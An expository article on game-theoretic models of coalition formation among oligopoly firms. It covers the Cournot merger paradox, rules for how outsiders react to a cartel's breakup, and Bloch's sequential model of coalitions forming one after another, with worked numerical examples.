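# Equilibrium models of coalition formation in oligopoly and what they assume about outsiders

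## Cartels, rival firms and payoffs that depend on every merger

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, each large enough that its own output moves the price. These firms can earn more by acting together, either by forming a cartel, in which separate firms agree on how much to sell, or by merging into one company. The theory of coalition formation in oligopoly, a branch of game theory, asks which firms will join forces when each pursues its own profit. This is hard to predict because a group's profit depends on the firms outside it, the outsiders, and on whether they form groups too. Earlier theory assumed how outsiders would group. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, and Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, derived this from the outsiders' own incentives, in models where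 firms form groups one after another.

One theory can cover both cartels and mergers if the mergers don't reduce costs. Asker and Nocke (2021), in *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*, note that such a merger looks like an especially efficient way to collude, and they quote George Stigler, who in 1964 called merger the most comprehensive form of collusion. According to Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, a cartel is equivalent to such a merger when its members sign a binding agreement on their joint prices or quantities. This is a strong condition because courts in most countries will not enforce a price-fixing contract. Cartels can still do great damage without a binding agreement. Asker and Nocke report estimates that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, caused welfare losses of between $700 billion and $5.7 trillion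 from 1970 to 2014.

### Competition in quantities

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of such a market in 1838. Each seller decides how much to sell, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take everything on offer. Suppose the price is p = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold and a and b are constants, and every firm can make any quantity at the same cost c per unit. Let k sellers compete.

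One more unit brings a seller the margin p − c. It also lowers the price by b on each of the q units that the seller was selling anyway, which costs bq. The seller expands until the two effects balance, so that

p − c = bq.

The left-hand side is the same for everyone, so all k sellers choose the same q, and the total is Q = kq. Putting this into the price equation gives a − bkq − c = bq, and hence

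q = (a − c) / (b(k+1)).

Profit is the margin times the quantity, or bq × q, which comes to (a − c)² / (b(k+1)²). Nothing in the argument depends on the size of (a − c)²/b, so we may choose units of money in which it equals 1. Each of k sellers then earns

1/(k+1)².

A monopolist earns 1/4, each of two sellers 1/9, each of three 1/16 and each of ten 1/121. Total industry profit also falls, from 1/4 with one seller to 2/9 with two and 3/16 with three, so the firms' combined profit is always highest when they act as a single seller.

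The quantities just derived form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. With two sellers, each sells (a − c)/(3b), and neither would earn more by selling a different amount while its rival still sold (a − c)/(3b).

### A coalition's worth

A coalition is a group of firms that signs a binding agreement and acts as one seller, as three cement makers would if they jointly set their total output. A firm on its own, called a singleton, counts as a coalition of one. A coalition structure is a division of all firms into separate coalitions, such as a cartel of three and a singleton in a market with four cement makers. The grand coalition is a single coalition of every firm, which in a market is the full cartel.

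In this model, a coalition's profit does not depend on how many firms it contains. Five firms under one agreement have the same unit cost as a single firm, face the same buyers and also choose one total quantity. The k in the profit formula is therefore the number of coalitions, not the number of firms. A coalition's worth is its total profit. If nine of ten firms form a cartel and the tenth stays out, the market has two sellers, each with a worth of 1/9. Each cartel member then gets 1/81 if the nine share equally.

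Traditional cooperative game theory has no room for this kind of dependence. Its basic tool, the characteristic function, gives each coalition one number, whatever the remaining players do. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced it with something more general. A partition function is a rule that gives each coalition's worth for every possible coalition structure, so that the same cartel can have one worth when its rivals compete with each other and a different one when they have merged. For three firms in the Cournot market it looks like this:

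| Coalition structure | Coalitions (k) | Worth of each coalition | Profit per firm, with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| One firm alone, two together | 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 for the lone firm, 1/18 for each partner |
| All separate | 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The number of ways firms can group themselves grows quickly with the number of firms. Ten firms can form 1,023 different coalitions, but they can divide themselves into coalitions in 115,975 ways. The Cournot market is a simple case because a coalition's worth depends only on how many coalitions there are, not on which firms belong to it. Ray and Vohra find it telling for that reason, since a characteristic function can only express the reverse, where worth depends on the coalition itself and not on how the other firms are grouped.

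### Why outsiders gain from a merger

The middle row of the table is puzzling because the two firms lose by merging. They earned 1/16 each as competitors, or 1/8 together, but earn only 1/9 once merged. The profit of the firm outside the merger rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

*Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) gives the quantities behind these profits. Measured in units of (a − c)/b, each of the three firms sells 1/4 before the merger. Afterwards the merged firm sells 1/3, down from the 1/2 that the two partners sold before, and the outsider raises its sales from 1/4 to 1/3. Total sales fall from 3/4 to 2/3, so the price rises, and the outsider gets the higher price on its larger sales. The partners cut back because, as one firm, they take into account that each one's sales lower the price the other receives, which they ignored as rivals.

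The merger fails only because the outsider reacts. If the outsider kept selling 1/4, the merged firm would do best to sell 3/8 and would earn 9/64, more than the 8/64 that the partners earned apart. But the outsider can then profit by selling more, which leads the merged firm to sell a little less, and the adjustment ends when both sell 1/3. By then the partners have lost more to the outsider's expansion than they gained from coordinating. *Resolving the Merger Paradox* (Milenković, 2025) compares the merger to a public good because every firm in the market benefits from the softer competition, but only the merging firms pay for it.

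### The four-fifths threshold

How large must a merger be before it pays? Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, answered this for Cournot's original setting. Let m of n firms merge while the others stay separate. Before the merger the m firms earn m/(n+1)² between them. After it the market has n − m + 1 sellers, and the merged firm earns 1/(n−m+2)². The merger therefore pays, or at least breaks even, only if

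m(n−m+2)² ≤ (n+1)².

With ten firms the right-hand side is 11² = 121. A merger of nine gives 9 × 3² = 81, which passes. A merger of eight gives 8 × 4² = 128, which narrowly fails. The eight firms would earn 1/16 (0.0625) after merging, compared with a combined 8/121 (about 0.066) as competitors. Smaller mergers fail by wider margins, with 245 for a merger of five and 200 for a merger of two.

The general threshold follows from a little algebra. Both sides of the condition are equal at m = 1, since a merger of one firm changes nothing. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic m² − (2n+3)m + (n+1)² = 0, and its smaller root is

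m = (2n + 3 − √(4n+5)) / 2.

Any merger of fewer firms than this number loses money. For n = 10 the root is about 8.15, so at least nine firms must merge to profit. For n = 5 it is exactly 4, so a merger of four firms just breaks even, and this 80 percent share is the lowest the formula yields. Dunaway computes 81.5 percent for ten firms, 83.1 percent for fifteen and 84.5 percent for twenty, and the share rises towards 100 percent as n grows. In an industry of three or four firms, only a merger of all of them is profitable.

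Firms that stay out of a merger gain far more than firms that join, even when the merger is above the threshold. When nine of ten firms merge and share the profit equally, each member's profit rises from 1/121 to 1/81, or about 50%. The tenth firm's profit rises from 1/121 to 1/9, more than thirteenfold.

The result depends on some of the model's simplifications, but linear demand is not essential. Cowan (2024), in *The profitability of mergers in symmetric Cournot oligopoly*, uses a measure of demand curvature that is 0 for a straight line, and proves that two-firm mergers that do not create a monopoly are unprofitable whenever curvature is at most 1. Every merger is profitable if curvature is at least as high as the number of firms, but in an industry of ten firms that requires very sharply curved demand.

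Cost savings can make a merger profitable, though they may have to be large. In Milenković's example with 24 firms, two identical firms earn 2,304 between them before merging and 1,250 after. If one of the two has higher costs and the merger moves all its production to the lower-cost partner, the merger is profitable only when the higher unit cost was about 23 to 25 percent above the partner's, and at 25 percent the higher-cost firm could not have stayed in the market anyway. Dunaway puts the savings from actual mergers at around 1 to 2 percent.

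The order of moves makes a bigger difference. Dunaway calculates that if merging lets two of four firms commit to their output before the others choose theirs, the pair's profit rises from 2/25 to 1/12 and the outsiders lose. So the claim that outsiders always gain depends on all firms choosing quantities at the same time, as the models of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra assume when applied to Cournot markets.

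### From given mergers to chosen ones

Salant and colleagues took the merger as given and computed its consequences. They thought some of these were bizarre, and attributed them to treating market structure as given. Milenković reports that Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro later objected that nobody would propose a merger that lost money for its participants. But when firms choose their partners, a firm considering whether to join or leave a cartel has to work out how the others will respond.

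The classical test of whether a full cartel will hold is the core: the set of divisions of the grand coalition's profit that no group can improve on by leaving. For three Cournot firms, the profit to divide is 1/4. If a firm that leaves expects the other two to stay together, it expects to earn 1/9. Keeping all three firms in would then take 3/9, which is more than the cartel has, so the core is empty. If the firm instead expects the other two to split up, it expects to earn only 1/16. Equal shares of 1/12 are then enough to keep everyone in, and the core contains many divisions. The two cases differ only in what the departing firm expects the outsiders to do. Theorists have turned several such expectations into fixed rules labelled with Greek letters.

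Backward induction, which solves a game from its last decision back to its first, can replace a fixed rule. A firm uses it when it works out how its rivals would answer a price cut before deciding whether to make one. Ray and Vohra apply it to the three firms. In any full cartel, at least one member receives no more than 1/12 and is tempted to leave by the 1/9 it would earn against a united pair. But the remaining two would share 1/9, so one of them would get no more than 1/18 and could earn 1/16 by breaking away. The pair would therefore split, and the first firm to leave would also earn only 1/16. A firm with a share of 1/12 foresees this and stays.

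The same reasoning rules out empty threats. Suppose the two other firms warn the third that if it leaves, they will flood the market until the price drops to cost. Once it has left, carrying out the threat would destroy their own profit, so they would not do it. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires each player's strategy to be its best course from every point of the game onward, including points the players never reach.

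Outsiders sometimes stay together. In a second example, Ray and Vohra consider three parties that provide a public good. If all three cooperate, each gets 1. If one leaves and the other two carry on, the leaver gets 2 because it still benefits from what they provide, and the two get 0.25 each. If all act alone, they get nothing. The remaining pair therefore does better by staying together, and the leaver can count on that. This makes the full agreement hard to sustain, because it cannot give each of its three members 2.

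When a firm or group breaks away, which coalitions do the others form? With three players, the answer takes only a few lines to work out. With ten firms, the nine left after one departs can group themselves into coalitions in 21,147 ways, and each of the nine must make the same calculation about the others.

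## Fixed rules for guessing how outsiders react

Before the work of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra, theorists assumed a rule for how outsiders behave once a coalition has left, instead of deriving their behavior. They assigned the coalition the profit it would earn under that rule. This reduced the many values that a partition function gives each coalition to one, leaving an ordinary characteristic function whose core they could find with traditional methods.

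### Outsiders who do their worst

The alpha rule, the oldest and most pessimistic, defines a coalition's worth as the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) traces this approach to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory in 1944 and worked mainly with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Outsiders in such a game hurt the coalition as much as possible when they pursue their own interests. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg extended the rule to other games in 1960, but this justification doesn't hold there, because outsiders may hurt themselves by hurting the coalition.

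Under the alpha rule, the coalition moves first and the outsiders then choose whatever hurts it most, while under the beta rule the outsiders commit first and the coalition then chooses its best response. Currarini and Marini describe the alpha worth as what a coalition can guarantee itself, and the beta worth as what nobody can prevent it from getting. In the Cournot market with linear demand, both worths are zero for any coalition smaller than the full cartel, because the outsiders can produce so much that no profit is left. The core then contains every division of the full cartel's profit in which no firm makes a loss, including one that gives a single firm the entire profit of 1/4.

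Ray and Vohra call this prediction absurd because it rests on the empty threat of a flooded market. Currarini and Marini reply that the rule was meant to give a lower bound on what a coalition can earn, not a literal forecast. But a lower bound of zero for every group of firms rules out almost nothing, and they concede that the resulting cores are typically very large.

Caution looks more sensible when outsiders can choose only their partners and not ruinous outputs. de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, let a coalition object to a coalition structure only if all its members would be better off however the others regroup. They want to discard a structure only when they are confident it is unstable, and they point out that any other expectation would give a smaller core. In the Cournot market, the worst regrouping for a coalition of s firms is that all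 n − s outsiders stand alone, since every extra seller lowers everyone's profit. The coalition then earns 1/(n−s+2)², which is still above zero.

### Outsiders who split up or stay together

Two further rules come from a game that Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz proposed in 1983, in which every player simultaneously names the coalition it wants to join. In the gamma version, a coalition forms only if all its members named exactly that coalition. In the delta version, players who named the same coalition end up together even if other players in that coalition chose differently. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, illustrates this with three players. Players 1 and 2 each name the coalition of all three, but player 3 names the coalition of itself and player 2. Under gamma all three end up alone, and under delta players 1 and 2 form a pair.

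The gamma and delta rules are like two kinds of cartel contract. Under gamma, the contract lapses as soon as one signatory withdraws, and the remaining firms act independently. Under delta, it stays in force among the remaining firms, which continue as a cartel.

A second version of gamma comes from Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, who used it in 1997 to study agreements on cross-border pollution. They assumed that all outsiders become singletons, whereas Hart and Kurz dissolved only the coalitions that had lost a member. The two versions differ in Abe's example with eight players. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 form one coalition, 4, 5 and 6 another, and 7 and 8 a third, and then 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. In Hart and Kurz's version, 1, 2, 5 and 6 are now alone, while 7 and 8 stay together because nobody left them. Under Chander and Tulkens's assumption, 7 and 8 split up as well. Under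 Hart and Kurz's delta rule, 1 stays with 2, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8.

When firms leave the full cartel, the two versions of the gamma rule give the same result, because every outsider belonged to the coalition that lost members. For the same reason, the delta rule puts all the outsiders into one rival cartel.

The most optimistic assumption is core stability, Bloch's name for the idea that a coalition leaves if any coalition structure containing it would make its members better off. In effect, the deviators expect outsiders to do whatever is best for the deviators. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, credit this idea to Prakash Shenoy's 1979 work. In the Cournot market, a coalition does best when all its rivals merge, because it then earns the profit of one of two sellers, 1/9. Core stability therefore gives a coalition that leaves the full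 cartel the same profit as delta does.

The table shows what a single firm expects if it leaves the full cartel. If it stayed and the cartel split profits equally, it would earn 1/12 in an industry of three firms and 1/40 in an industry of ten.

| Rule | What the outsiders do | Lone firm's profit, 3 firms | Lone firm's profit, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | Flood the market | 0 | 0 |
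| Gamma | Split into singletons | 1/16 | 1/121 |
| Delta | Stay together | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Core stability | Whatever suits the leaver best | 1/9 | 1/9 |

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies games with positive externalities, in which a coalition gains when outsiders merge. In these games, a coalition's expected profit lies between its gamma worth and its delta worth, whatever probabilities it assigns to the outsiders' possible groupings.

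### The verdict on the full cartel

With three firms, gamma requires that each firm receive at least 1/16 and each pair at least the 1/9 it would earn against the third. If every firm gets at least 1/16, each pair gets at least 1/8, which is more than 1/9, so only the condition on single firms matters. The core contains every division of the cartel's profit of 1/4 in which no firm gets less than 1/16. One firm could get as much as 1/8, twice the share of each of its partners. Under delta or core stability the core is empty, because the three firms together demand more than the cartel earns.

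When one member leaves a three-member agreement, the gamma rule assumes that the remaining pair splits up, and the delta rule assumes that it stays together. Ray and Vohra instead use backward induction to work out what the pair would do. In a three-firm Cournot market with linear demand and identical constant unit costs, the pair would split, as gamma assumes. In their public-good example it would stay together, so a theorist who applied gamma there would wrongly conclude that no member would gain by leaving the full agreement.

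The clash between the rules persists in larger industries. Suppose the full cartel of n firms shares equally, so that a group of s firms receives s/(4n). Under gamma the group would earn 1/(n−s+2)² by leaving, and it gains only if

s(n−s+2)² < 4n.

This never happens. Write t for the number of outsiders, so that n = s + t. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

s(t+2)² − 4(s+t) = t(st + 4s − 4).

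Since s is at least 1, this is positive whenever there is at least one outsider. Every group that leaves therefore loses, and Currarini and Marini use this to prove that the core under gamma is never empty in the linear Cournot market. With ten firms, the right-hand side of the inequality is 40, and the left-hand side is 121 for a lone firm, 245 for a group of five and 81 for a group of nine. The group of nine comes closest to gaining, but its members would earn 1/81 each instead of 1/40.

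Every group would strictly lose by leaving the cartel, so the shares need not be equal. Currarini and Marini note that the cartel could give one firm only what it would earn alone (1/121 in an industry of ten firms) and split the rest equally among the others.

Under the delta rule, the cartel always fails when there are three or more firms. At least one member gets no more than 1/(4n), and it could earn 1/9 by leaving, which is more whenever 4n exceeds 9. If s firms leave together and split 1/9 equally, each earns more than an equal share of the cartel's profit as long as s is below 4n/9, or about 44 percent of the industry. In an industry of ten, any group of up to four firms would gain. A cartel of two survives because each firm gets 1/8 by staying and 1/9 by leaving.

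Whether the full cartel is stable also depends on when firms set their output. So far the deviators and the outsiders have chosen their quantities at the same time. Currarini and Marini also consider deviators who commit to a quantity first, while the outsiders split up as under gamma and then respond. A lone deviator then earns 1/(4n), the same as an equal share of the cartel's profit. The full cartel is still stable, but equal sharing is the only division left in the core.

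### How reasonable are the guesses?

The gamma rule is less convincing in larger industries. When one of ten firms leaves, the rule assumes that the other nine break up and earn 1/121 each, although they would earn 1/81 each if they stayed together. It is hard to see why they would all accept the lower profit. The contract lapses when one member withdraws, but that only partly explains the breakup, since the nine could immediately sign a new one.

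Chander has since offered a better defence in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (2015), where players judge each move by where the whole chain of moves ends, not by what they earn along the way. Suppose one of the ten firms leaves the full cartel. Each of the other nine then earns 1/81, less than the 1/40 it had before, so they leave one by one until all ten are alone and earning 1/121 each. At that point every firm gains from forming the full cartel again. The firm that left first ends up with 1/40, the same as before, so it gains nothing by leaving. Chander supports this argument with a repeated game in which negotiations begin with all players alone and start again whenever they end that way, so a complete break-up is always temporary.

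The defence works only if the first firm can come back. If its departure is final, as Ray and Vohra assume in their three-firm argument, the full cartel of ten cannot re-form, and the nine have no reason to go through a stage that costs them money. Gamma therefore suits industries where firms can always reopen talks better than industries where leaving is permanent.

The argument for delta is that the remaining firms already have an agreement and need do nothing to keep it. Abe and Funaki call this "no reaction" and describe it as the state just after a deviation, before anyone has responded. They also call it the most myopic of the reactions, which is its weakness as a forecast. In the three-firm case, a firm that leaves expecting 1/9 will get only 1/16 if its former partners then split up.

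Bloch raises three objections to fixed rules. They are ad hoc, because theorists impose the outsiders' behaviour without deriving it from anything. They are myopic, because a coalition considers the immediate response to its move and not the final outcome. And even alpha, the rule that makes deviation hardest, does not guarantee that a stable coalition structure exists, as Hart and Kurz showed with an example in 1984. The Cournot cartel easily passes the alpha test, so the third objection does not affect it, but the first two do.

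In *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja*, a paper on cooperative games with uncertain payoffs, Kóczy (2019) finds that the core for more conservative players contains the core for less conservative ones. The more a group fears the outsiders' response, the fewer agreements it will upset. An analyst can therefore tell in which direction a rule errs if firms are bolder or more timid than it assumes, but not how bold real firms are. Later work tried to replace fixed rules altogether, for instance with the recursive core, which derives the outsiders' response by solving the game they play among themselves.

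### Axioms for expectations

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties any sensible expectation should have and see which rules satisfy them. *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games* (Bloch and van den Nouweland, 2014) does this for rules that map a deviating group to the coalitions it expects outsiders to form.

Their central axiom is subset consistency, which roughly requires a group and any part of it to have the same expectations about the players outside the group. Suppose that firm 1, if it left a five-firm cartel by itself, would expect firms 2 and 3 to form one pair and firms 4 and 5 another. If firms 1 and 2 left together, they would then have to expect firms 4 and 5 to be a pair and firm 3 to be alone, because its partner is now with firm 1.

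The rule then depends on what is required in addition to subset consistency. If the expectation must respond to how the outsiders were grouped before the deviation, only the projection rule remains, under which every coalition carries on with whichever members have not left. This is Hart and Kurz's delta. If the earlier grouping must make no difference, the exogenous rules remain, which take some grouping of all the players as given from the start and delete the deviators from it. These include both Chander and Tulkens's assumption that all outsiders stand alone and the assumption that they all join together, so these axioms do not determine which of the two to use.

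Bloch and van den Nouweland narrow the choice of rules further using superadditivity, the property that two coalitions can earn at least as much together as they do apart. They show that only the pessimistic rule, under which outsiders regroup in the way that hurts the deviators most, always produces a characteristic function with this property. Their argument assumes that mergers are profitable in the underlying game. In a Cournot market they often are not, as when two firms out of three merge and lose profit, so superadditivity is a weak reason to prefer the pessimistic rule there.

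In a summary of the work, Bloch and van den Nouweland propose the projection core and the pessimistic core as the natural candidates for testing stability. For a full Cournot cartel, these are the delta core and the gamma core, respectively. The delta core is empty whenever there are three or more firms, while the gamma core is never empty, so the axioms do not settle the original disagreement.

Subset consistency is open to doubt in this market because it can rule out forecasts that follow from the outsiders' own profits. If one firm leaves a full cartel of seven, the other six earn 1/54 each by staying together and 1/64 each by splitting up. If four leave as a group, the remaining three earn 1/27 each together and 1/25 each apart. Assuming outsiders choose the more profitable option, the lone firm should expect the other six to stay united, and the group of four should expect the remaining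 three to split. Subset consistency rules out this pair of forecasts, because three firms that are united in the lone firm's forecast must also be united in the forecast of any larger group containing that firm.

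## Bloch's model: coalitions that form one after another

In Bloch's 1996 model, firms that have not yet joined a coalition choose their own partners, so the model needs no rule about what outsiders do. The game fixes only who proposes, who answers and what happens after a refusal. It predicts that if one firm leaves a cartel of seven, the other six will stay together, but if four leave, the remaining three will split up, because in each case they earn more that way.

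### The rules of play

The model takes the order of the players as given. The first player proposes a coalition that includes itself. The other proposed members accept or refuse one at a time, in the same order, so if firm 2 proposes a cartel with firms 1 and 3, firm 1 answers first. If they all accept, the coalition forms, its members leave the game, and the first remaining player makes the next proposal. If someone refuses, that player must make the next proposal. A player can always propose to stand alone, which needs nobody's consent. The players receive their payoffs only once everyone belongs to a coalition.

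Once a coalition has formed, it can't admit new members or break up, even if all its members want it to. In their survey *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) place the model among those with irreversible agreements, as opposed to those in which agreements expire or the parties can renegotiate them.

Delay does not reduce payoffs, so an agreement reached after a hundred refusals is worth as much as an immediate one. Endless disagreement still cannot be an equilibrium, because a player who never joins a coalition gets zero and could always get a positive payoff by forming a coalition of one.

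Bloch took this sequence of moves from bargaining theory. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Reinhard Selten, and later Kalyan Chatterjee and colleagues, extended it to larger groups, where a proposal names both a coalition and a division of its worth. In their games, a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do. Bloch let it depend on how outsiders organize themselves and, to keep the model manageable, removed the bargaining over shares.

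### Why shares are fixed

Bloch describes the gains from cooperation with a valuation, a function that gives each player's payoff in every possible coalition structure. In the Cournot market with equal sharing, a firm in a coalition of t members earns

1/(t(k+1)²)

when there are k coalitions in all. Since the valuation fixes every payoff in advance, a player's only decision is whom to join. A firm cannot win over a reluctant partner by offering it a larger share.

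Bloch admits that this may look like "a high price to pay" and defends it in two ways. In several earlier models, players first form coalitions and then divide the proceeds by a set formula, so when they choose partners they already know what they would receive in each coalition structure. Valuations also arise naturally in economic applications. Besides cartels, Bloch mentions firms that share research but compete in the market, communities that benefit from their neighbours' public goods, and customs unions.

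The assumption of equal shares is easy to accept when firms are identical, but harder when one firm has lower costs than the rest. Bloch named bargaining over shares as the most important topic for future research. Ray and Vohra, who let players bargain over shares, see their results for identical players as a vindication of the assumption.

### How the remaining firms answer a departure

Suppose that firm 1 of seven stands alone. Firm 2 moves next and can form a coalition of any size from one to six. To compare these options it has to predict what the firms after it will do. If it stops short of uniting all six, at most five firms remain undecided and two coalitions have already left. The remaining firms then do best to stand alone. Five of them, for example, would earn 1/80 each united and 1/64 each apart. Firm 2 therefore faces these choices:

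| Size of firm 2's coalition | Sellers in the market | Profit per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/98 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/108 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/100 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/80 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/54 |

If firm 1 stands alone, the next firm proposes a cartel of six. The other five accept, because a firm that refused would have to make the next proposal and would face the same payoffs. Firm 1 anticipates this, so it expects a profit of 1/9 from standing alone and 1/28 from a full cartel, and it stands alone.

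If the first four firms leave as a group instead, the fifth earns 1/25 by standing alone, 1/32 in a pair and 1/27 in a cartel of three. It stands alone, and the other two do the same. The four firms in the cartel then earn 1/100 each. They would earn 1/64 each if they dissolved it, but they cannot, because they have left the game. In equilibrium firms foresee this, so no such group forms.

As these examples show, outsiders that are still undecided in Bloch's model make their best choice given which firms have left, and outsiders that have already left make no further choices. Kóczy (2015), in *Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core*, stresses that players in a similar game do not "respond" to the coalitions already formed, and above all do not punish them. They pursue their own profit, which may help or hurt the firms that left.

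### Equilibria, and a game without a simple one

A strategy is a plan for what a player will propose and how they will respond at every point the game could reach. Bloch shows that the game always has a subgame perfect equilibrium. The standard existence theorem covers games in which the distant future hardly matters, but in this game an agreement counts in full however late it comes. Bloch therefore first assumes that players discount later payoffs slightly, so that the theorem applies. Bloch then uses the finite number of coalition structures to argue that, if players are patient enough, the equilibrium strategies remain optimal as the discounting approaches zero.

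Such equilibria can rest on elaborate memories of who refused whom. Bloch therefore concentrates on stationary strategies, which depend only on the coalitions already formed and the offer now on the table. An equilibrium in such strategies is a stationary perfect equilibrium, and some games have none. Bloch's example has three players with these payoffs:

| Coalition structure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
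| a and b together, c alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b and c together, a alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| a and c together, b alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All together, or all alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player a most wants to join b, who most wants to join c, who most wants to join a. Player a moves first. Any outcome that gives a a payoff of 1 is unstable, because a could propose a pair to c, who would accept because that pair gives c its best possible payoff. Two candidate outcomes remain.

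Suppose a and b form a pair. Player b could earn 3 with c, so b accepts a's offer only if c would reject b's. Player c would earn 2 with b, so c rejects b's offer only if a would accept one from c. But under stationary strategies b accepts a's offer every time, so a can always earn 3 and would reject 2 with c. The pair therefore cannot form in a stationary equilibrium.

Now suppose a and c form a pair. Player a settles for c only if b would refuse a, and b refuses only if it expects c to accept its offer. But c would refuse b, because c knows that a always accepts its offers, which are worth 3 to c. So this case also leads to a contradiction.

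Without stationarity, a and b can stay together if the players' strategies depend on how many times a has made its offer to b. The players expect a to accept c after an odd number of offers, and c to accept b after an even number. If b refuses the first offer and turns to c, then c refuses and joins a, which leaves b with 1, so b accepts the first offer. Player a would accept c because, if it made b a second offer instead, the count would be even and b would refuse, expecting c to accept. The count does not affect payoffs and matters only because the players expect it to.

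Stationarity rules out this kind of bookkeeping, but rational play doesn't imply it. Ray and Vohra, who also assume stationarity, admit that there is "no logically convincing way" to rule out the other equilibria, and defend stationary play as an interesting and perhaps focal way to behave.

Stationarity also has a drawback, which Kóczy illustrates with six players who can each earn 2 in the grand coalition. Suppose player 1 has left alone and players 2 and 3 have left as a pair. If 4 and 5 then join up and 6 stands alone, the pair gets only 2 in total, but player 1 gets 3. If 5 and 6 join up and 4 stands alone, player 1 gets nothing and the pair gets 6. The first response deters the pair from leaving but rewards player 1, and the second does the reverse. Players 4, 5 and 6 would need to know who left first to choose between them, but a stationary strategy cannot depend on that.

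The three-player cycle persists under small changes in the payoffs. It also persists under any order of play, because the three players are in equivalent positions. Bloch traces the problem to disagreement about partners. If the players could bargain freely over shares, a player could make itself a more attractive partner by asking for less, and the problem would disappear.

### Equilibrium and core stability

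A coalition structure is core stable if no group of firms wants to leave it, even when the group expects outsiders to regroup in its favour. Bloch proves that if the sequential game has a stationary equilibrium for some order of play, then every core stable structure is the outcome of a stationary equilibrium under that order.

The proof constructs strategies in which each player proposes the coalition it belongs to in the core stable structure and accepts that coalition when someone else proposes it. A player accepts any other coalition only if it would end up better off. If someone proposes a different coalition, at least one of its members would not gain from it, because the original structure is core stable. That member refuses and proposes its own coalition from the original structure, so the attempt fails. If players nevertheless form a coalition that is not in the structure, everyone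 switches to the stationary equilibrium that the theorem assumes.

That last step fails if no stationary equilibrium exists. In another of Bloch's examples, four players earn 5 each in the grand coalition and at most 3 each in any other structure, yet the game has no stationary perfect equilibrium. If player a left alone, the other three would be caught in the cycle described above. A perfect equilibrium has to specify optimal play even after that departure, although no sensible player would leave.

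Kóczy proposes a weaker condition, subgame consistency, which requires optimal play only after departures that could benefit the player who makes them. In Bloch's example, player a never earns more than 1 by leaving, so the cycle no longer matters and the grand coalition survives. Bloch instead restricts the class of games. A stationary equilibrium exists for any order of play if the full game has a core stable structure and so does every smaller game that remains after some players have left.

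Neither result helps with Cournot cartels. A firm that leaves alone can always hope for a profit of 1/9, and an industry of three or more firms never earns enough to give every firm that much, so no structure is core stable.

### Equilibrium and alpha stability

Under alpha stability, a group leaves only if it can guarantee all its members a gain. Although this makes leaving hard, none of the equilibrium structures in Bloch's example with five players is alpha stable.

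| Coalition structure | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with b, c with d, e alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| b with c, the rest alone | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b with c, a with e, d alone | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b with c, d with e, a alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| a with c, d with e, b alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d with e, the rest alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

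The alpha stable structures are the three in which b and c form a pair. The only stationary equilibrium outcome is the one in the first row, whoever moves first.

Players b and c would like to pair up and earn 5 each. But once they left, d and e would pair up to earn 5 each, and b and c would end up with 1. Player b foresees this and accepts a's offer, which is worth 4. Player c then pairs with d for 3 each. If c moves first, it also proposes to d. Player d has no reason to hold out for e, because if d and e paired up, b would stand alone to earn 2, and d would get only 1.

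The two tests disagree for opposing reasons. In the second row, d and e would gain by pairing up. Under alpha stability, they are deterred because a, b and c could regroup, with a joining c and b standing alone, and hold d and e to a payoff of 1. Player b would even gain from this, earning 2 instead of 1. In the sequential game, however, b and c have already left as a pair and can't regroup to retaliate, so irreversible agreements make some deviations easier.

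The first row fails the alpha test because b, c and d could deviate together. If b paired with c and d stood alone, they would earn 5, 5 and 4, whatever a and e did. No player can propose this deviation in Bloch's game, since a proposal names a single coalition and d cannot commit to standing alone before its turn. Once b and c had formed their pair, d would prefer to join e and earn 5. Deviations are harder in this game because players look ahead and separate coalitions cannot coordinate a joint deviation.

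The disagreement persists under small changes in the payoffs, and Bloch reports that it extends to beta, gamma and delta stability. An analyst who assumes that firms make binding agreements one after another therefore cannot use the older tests even to narrow down the candidates.

### Identical firms choose sizes

The game is much simpler when players are identical, because payoffs then depend only on the sizes of the coalitions and all members of a coalition earn the same. Bloch looks for symmetric equilibria, in which all players respond to proposals in the same way and anyone proposing at a given point would propose a coalition of the same size.

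In such an equilibrium, every proposal is accepted immediately. Suppose a player refused a coalition of four. By symmetry, it would then propose a coalition of four itself, the others would refuse, and this would go on forever. Everyone would get zero, and any player could do better by standing alone. Since no one refuses, the sequence of coalition sizes determines the outcome.

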